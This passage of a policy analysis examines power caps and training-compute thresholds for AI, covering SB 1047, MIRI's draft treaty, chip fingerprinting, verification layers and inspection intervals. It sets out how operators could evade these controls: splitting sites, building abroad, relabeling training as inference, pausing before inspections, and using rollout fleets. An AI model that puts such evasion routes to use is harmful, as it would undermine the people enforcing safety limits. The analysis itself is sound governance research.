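AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* is the text of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have treated separate machines as one computing cluster if they were connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second and had a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. At OpenAI's average efficiency in late 2025, reaching that peak in 8-bit arithmetic would take about 55 MW.

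This definition would cover Epoch AI's imagined 23-site training run, whose links carry 60,000 times as much data per second. It might not cover the sites that generate rollouts, which need far less bandwidth. Sending them a few gigabytes of new parameters would take less than a second even at 100 gigabits per second, and a slower connection would also work. An operator could keep the trainer below the size limit and put the much larger rollout fleet in separate clusters.

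A government could instead add up all the sites that belong to one company. SB 53 similarly combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so inspectors would have to trace contracts as well as ownership. A company could also divide its orders among several cloud providers.

A national total works better because it makes ownership irrelevant. If the government allocates a fixed number of megawatts among all grid connections that feed AI chips, eleven sites of 9 MW use as much of the total as one site of 99 MW. A company can still benefit from a minimum size by keeping its sites below it, but the government can set that minimum far below 10 MW and rely on the utilities' meters. The hardest sites to find would be small ones with their own generators, because they do not appear in a utility's records.

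Hiding the same megawatts across many small sites is possible, but it costs money and involves landlords, builders and electricians who might talk. Only a few engineers might know that a training run has been falsely labeled. Undeclared sites therefore seem more likely to be discovered than false labels, though nobody has measured either likelihood.

### Domestic or foreign

The easiest way around a national power cap is to build abroad. If a country caps its AI data centers at 70 MW, a company can build another 30 MW in another country without concealing or relabeling the power, because the cap does not apply there. Training is particularly easy to move abroad because the developer only needs to bring home the finished parameters.

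An EU rule about models can reach further than an EU power cap. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the cap would not affect most of the world's computing. The AI Act applies to any model sold in the EU, even one trained in Texas, and the Commission can restrict its sale. Verifying a foreign developer's count of operations would still be difficult, but a company that wants European customers has a reason to cooperate.

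An agreement among the countries with most of the world's data centers would largely stop companies from avoiding the cap by building abroad. A site that an American company built in another member country would count toward that country's total, so the company would have to persuade that country's government to give up some of its allowance. Companies could still build in countries outside the agreement, where members would have to rely on satellites and records of chip sales. A 100 MW site would need the equivalent of about 92,000 H100s, and the few companies that can make such chips could report the sale. A country acting alone would find it harder to police sites abroad than to separate training from inference at home, because its inspectors have no authority in other countries.

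## Using a power cap together with a limit on training

Since a power cap cannot separate training from inference, a government could add a second rule that limits training directly. The cap would then limit how quickly an operator who broke that rule could finish a forbidden run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, has published a detailed draft treaty with such a limit on training. The 10^24 limit in the earlier examples comes from this draft. The draft contains no power cap, but its monitoring rules show where one would fit.

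### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement sets three thresholds.

| Operations | Work covered | Rule above the threshold |
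|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Any training run | The developer must declare the run and accept oversight |
| 10^23 | Further training of a finished model, including any model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| 10^24 | Any training run | Prohibited |

A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must show the coalition's technical body all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. An 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, so a developer cannot train more by switching to a shorter number format.

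The draft does not restrict most inference. It lets large data centers stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running old models under supervision. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an old one is not doing dangerous work. They accept that if a model that is dangerous to run already existed, the rules would have to cover inference too, with more invasive controls.

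That judgment is weaker now than in 2025. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on coding agents, so inference with finished models already helps build the next ones.

The definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and self-play but does not mention rollouts, so it is unclear whether a chip that only generates rollouts is taking part in the run. California's SB 53 leaves a similar question open.

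Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold partly by calculating how long a secret training run would take. At 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Including their share of server and network power, the chips draw about 23 kW. The draft therefore already limits computing speed to delay training, though only on chips that nobody monitors.

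At declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, power and heat measurements, and records of the operator's workloads to check what the chips were doing. The technical body could also restrict the chips' speed or the bandwidth between them, so that inference remained possible but training became impractical. If the body still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. A power meter is well suited to checking that they are off, because chips cannot compute without power. The inspector would only have to make sure that no backup generator was running.

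The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites per year in each country, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

### Records kept by the chips

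The idea of verifying limits on training by inspecting chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this proposal, at random times, built-in software on each chip saves a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory and stores a short fingerprint of that copy where the operator cannot change it. The operator keeps a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

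An inspector later picks some chips at random and asks the operator which run each fingerprint came from. To check the answer, the inspector repeats parts of that run on trusted machines and sees whether they produce the saved parameters. The operator cannot easily invent a harmless run that would produce the same parameters. The method reveals how large a run was and what data and training methods the developer used.

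Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. For a hidden run that lasts as long as the period between inspections, Shavit's formula simplifies to

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect, p is the desired chance of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating fingerprint. At OpenAI's average efficiency in late 2025, a site with 10 MW of IT power has about 9,160 H100-equivalents. If the operator spreads a run of 10^24 operations over 30 days, the run needs at least 390 of them, or 4.2 percent. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips used in the run will hold at least one, so q is 0.04. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run, inspectors have to examine 57 chips a month.

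This guarantee covers only runs that reach 2 × 10^24 operations, because a fingerprint from before a run passed the limit does not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to take more samples to catch smaller runs.

Shavit calculates that finding a training run of 10^25 operations among ten million advanced chips worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At MIRI's threshold of 10^24, it would need about 2,300 inspectors.

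Shavit notes that inspectors could check inference in a similar way. Nobody has tested this, but it might help them tell rollouts from inference for the public, because the fingerprints should change much more often on a chip that keeps receiving new parameters.

The method depends on security features that many older chips lack. An operator with unlimited physical access can probably defeat even good security features, so inspectors would also have to look for signs of tampering. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as climate modeling. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from keeping these records.

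### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle be enough on its own to verify an agreement. The power meter is in the third layer.

| Layer | What it can reveal | What the inspector has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | False or missing declarations, from records the chip signs | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Early versions exist, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
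| Network taps | Data traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Taps that both sides have examined | Needs suitable devices and ways to analyze the traffic |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | More computing than the declared work requires | The sensors, and a separate cluster for repeating the work | Could be added to existing sites, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | That someone involved will speak up | Available now |
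| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent accounts | The interviewer's ability to notice lies | Available now |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including secret sites | The country's own agencies | In use now, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues also divide the inspector's task into three parts: establishing that declarations are accurate and the declared work is permitted, that known sites do no other work, and that no secret sites exist. A power meter helps mainly with the second part. It does not show that a declaration is true, and it does not measure chips in a building the inspector does not know about. An operator who wants to cheat will choose the easiest way, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. If a company can declare rollouts as customer service without being caught, a better meter adds very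 little.

Several methods could make the declarations easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimated in late 2024 how long each would take to develop.

Limits on network bandwidth could be ready within a year. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group could still serve users, because text uses little bandwidth, but it could not exchange training updates with other groups quickly enough to join a large run. Inspectors could check the cables with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. The limits might block permitted services that handle images or video.

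This method suits a high threshold better than a low one. At 30 percent utilization, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about five months without any outside connection, and the same number of GB200s could do it in two. The limits would also not prevent rollouts, which need little bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart expected the other methods to take longer:

- Comparing a chip's power use with a recording of approved work would take up to two years. Kimpson has since tried this on one chip, where adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of run.
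- Repeating parts of the declared work would take one to five years, mainly because both sides must trust the machines that repeat it.
- Chips that can run models but not practically train them would take one to four years. Some existing inference chips do not qualify, because users can adapt them for training.
- Sealing existing chips in tamper-proof cases, each with a second processor that monitors the chip, would take one to three years. Making new chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five.

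Inspectors can start sooner if operators let them read the code, but operators are least willing to grant that kind of access.

### How often inspectors must look

While these methods remain imperfect, a power cap can give inspectors time. It does not tell them whether a hidden run is under way, but it does tell them how quickly one could finish. The shortest possible time is

t = H / (P × e × u)

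where H is the training threshold and the other symbols are those of the earlier formula for computing under a cap. At 30 percent utilization, the 10 MW site reaches 10^24 operations in 51 hours. An inspector should assume that the whole site could be working on the run, because Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out undeclared work equal to a machine's full capacity from its energy use and number format alone.

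| Threshold | Shortest run at 10 MW | Shortest run at 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 31 minutes | 5.1 hours |
| 10^23 | 5.1 hours | 2.1 days |
| 10^24 | 2.1 days | 21 days |
| 10^26 | 213 days | 5.8 years |

Inspectors must check the 10 MW site every two days to be sure of looking at least once during a run of 10^24 operations. At an uncapped site drawing 2,000 MW, they would have to check every 15 minutes. Other proposed treaties would require very different schedules, since their thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The 10 MW site would reach the lowest threshold in three minutes and the highest in three weeks.

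Inspectors have two days at best to notice the run, and less if they want to stop it before it finishes, because they also need time to respond. MIRI's draft gives the host of a challenge inspection 24 hours, which leaves inspectors 27 hours to notice the run. If the operator achieves 50 percent utilization, as Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes only 31 hours, and inspectors have to notice it within about seven.

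Checks may also miss a run in progress. If each check independently has a 70 percent chance of finding the run, three checks find it 97 percent of the time. The interval between checks then falls from 51 hours to 17. Inspectors probably could not visit every site that often, so most checks would have to be automatic. The simulated facility meter, which caught most disguised runs within a day, would be fast enough for the 10 MW site, though nobody has tested it on rollouts.

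An operator who knows when inspectors are coming could pause the run, save a copy of the model and continue after they leave. Visits therefore have to be unannounced, or the chips have to keep records that outlast the run. With records like those Shavit proposes, monthly inspections can still prove a violation, but this may happen weeks after the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere, so inspections deter violations rather than prevent them.

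Linking sites also shortens the interval. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that uses 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which might cost 30 percent more than a run at one site. Each site draws about 6 MW and would take almost four days to reach 10^24 operations alone, but together they would take about six hours. Inspectors must therefore base the interval on all the power that one operator or country could combine, which is another reason to cap total power rather than the power of each site.

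The interval also shrinks every year. If operations per joule rise by 40 percent a year, the 51 hours become 36 after one year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A government that lowered the training threshold to match would have to plan for runs as short as 12 hours after one year and about three hours after two. This is partly why the draft also bans research into more efficient AI chips and training methods. A government that does not want to ban this research has to lower the cap quickly or check more often.

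Inspectors can gain time without a lower cap if they verify part of the work. If they reliably establish what 90 percent of the computing at the 10 MW site was for, at most 1 MW is left for a hidden run, which would then need 21 days. By the same calculation, inspectors who check once a month can leave about 71 MW unverified for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only 0.7 MW for 10^24.

For OpenAI's 950 MW of inference in 2025, inspectors would therefore have to verify 93 percent of the computing to enforce the higher threshold, and 99.9 percent to enforce the lower one of 10^24. Verifying 93 percent seems possible with methods now in development. But 99.9 percent leaves almost no room for mistakes, so the lower threshold requires either much more frequent checks or much less computing than people use today.

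### Four designs compared

A government could also cap two kinds of site separately. Sites with slow connections between small groups of chips, or with chips that are impractical for training, would count as inference-only and receive a high power cap. General sites, where the operator may run any workload, would receive a low one.

| Design | What it limits | What inspectors must verify | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
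|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cap alone | All AI computing | Megawatts, and that no AI chips run off the meter | Everyone who uses AI | Operators keep training and cut service to users |
| Training threshold alone | Operations in each run | What every large site is computing | Developers, who must open their records | A large site finishes a hidden run before anyone looks |
| Cap plus threshold | Total power and operations in each run | Megawatts, and what most of the chips are computing | Developers, and users if the cap is tight | Inspectors miss a run for longer than its minimum time |
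| Separate caps | Power at general sites, tightly, and at inference-only sites, loosely | Megawatts, and the cables and chips at inference-only sites | Researchers who need general sites, and users of services that need fast connections | Developers generate rollouts at inference-only sites |

Only a power cap used alone avoids the problem of operators relabeling training as inference. With a training threshold alone, an operator could hide a run of any size behind a false label. Combining the two still leaves operators a motive to lie, because what they may do depends on the label. But the cap limits how much training they can hide in a given time, and gives inspectors time to discover the lie.

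Separate caps also bring back the problem of relabeling, but the label applies to a building instead of a task. An operator can change a job's label in a minute, whereas rewiring thousands of chips takes longer and a camera can record it. Separate caps therefore work better against ordinary large training runs than a rule that relies on declarations.

The weakness of combining a power cap with a limit on training is reinforcement learning. Suppose a company receives 90 MW for inference-only sites and 10 MW for general ones. At Beam's ratio of generating chips to trainer chips, 10 MW of trainer chips at the general sites could use rollouts from another 39 to 54 MW at the inference-only sites. The company could then run a training campaign of up to 64 MW under a 10 MW limit on training. The government could forbid rollouts at the inference-only sites, but to enforce this, inspectors would need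 to know what happened to the answers after they left the building.

A government could also cap only the power whose use inspectors have not verified. MIRI's draft comes close to this. It allows unmonitored clusters 16 H100-equivalents and requires larger ones to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify them. A less strict version might allow each company 70 MW of unverified power, plus any amount for verified inference. Users would lose much less than under a general cap, and operators would have a reason to accept inspection. But a false declaration would then give a company extra megawatts as well as permission to train, so companies would gain more from relabeling training as inference than under any of the four designs in the table. This version is therefore safe only if inspectors can distinguish rollouts from service to customers, and no one has yet shown that they can do so from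 outside the chip.
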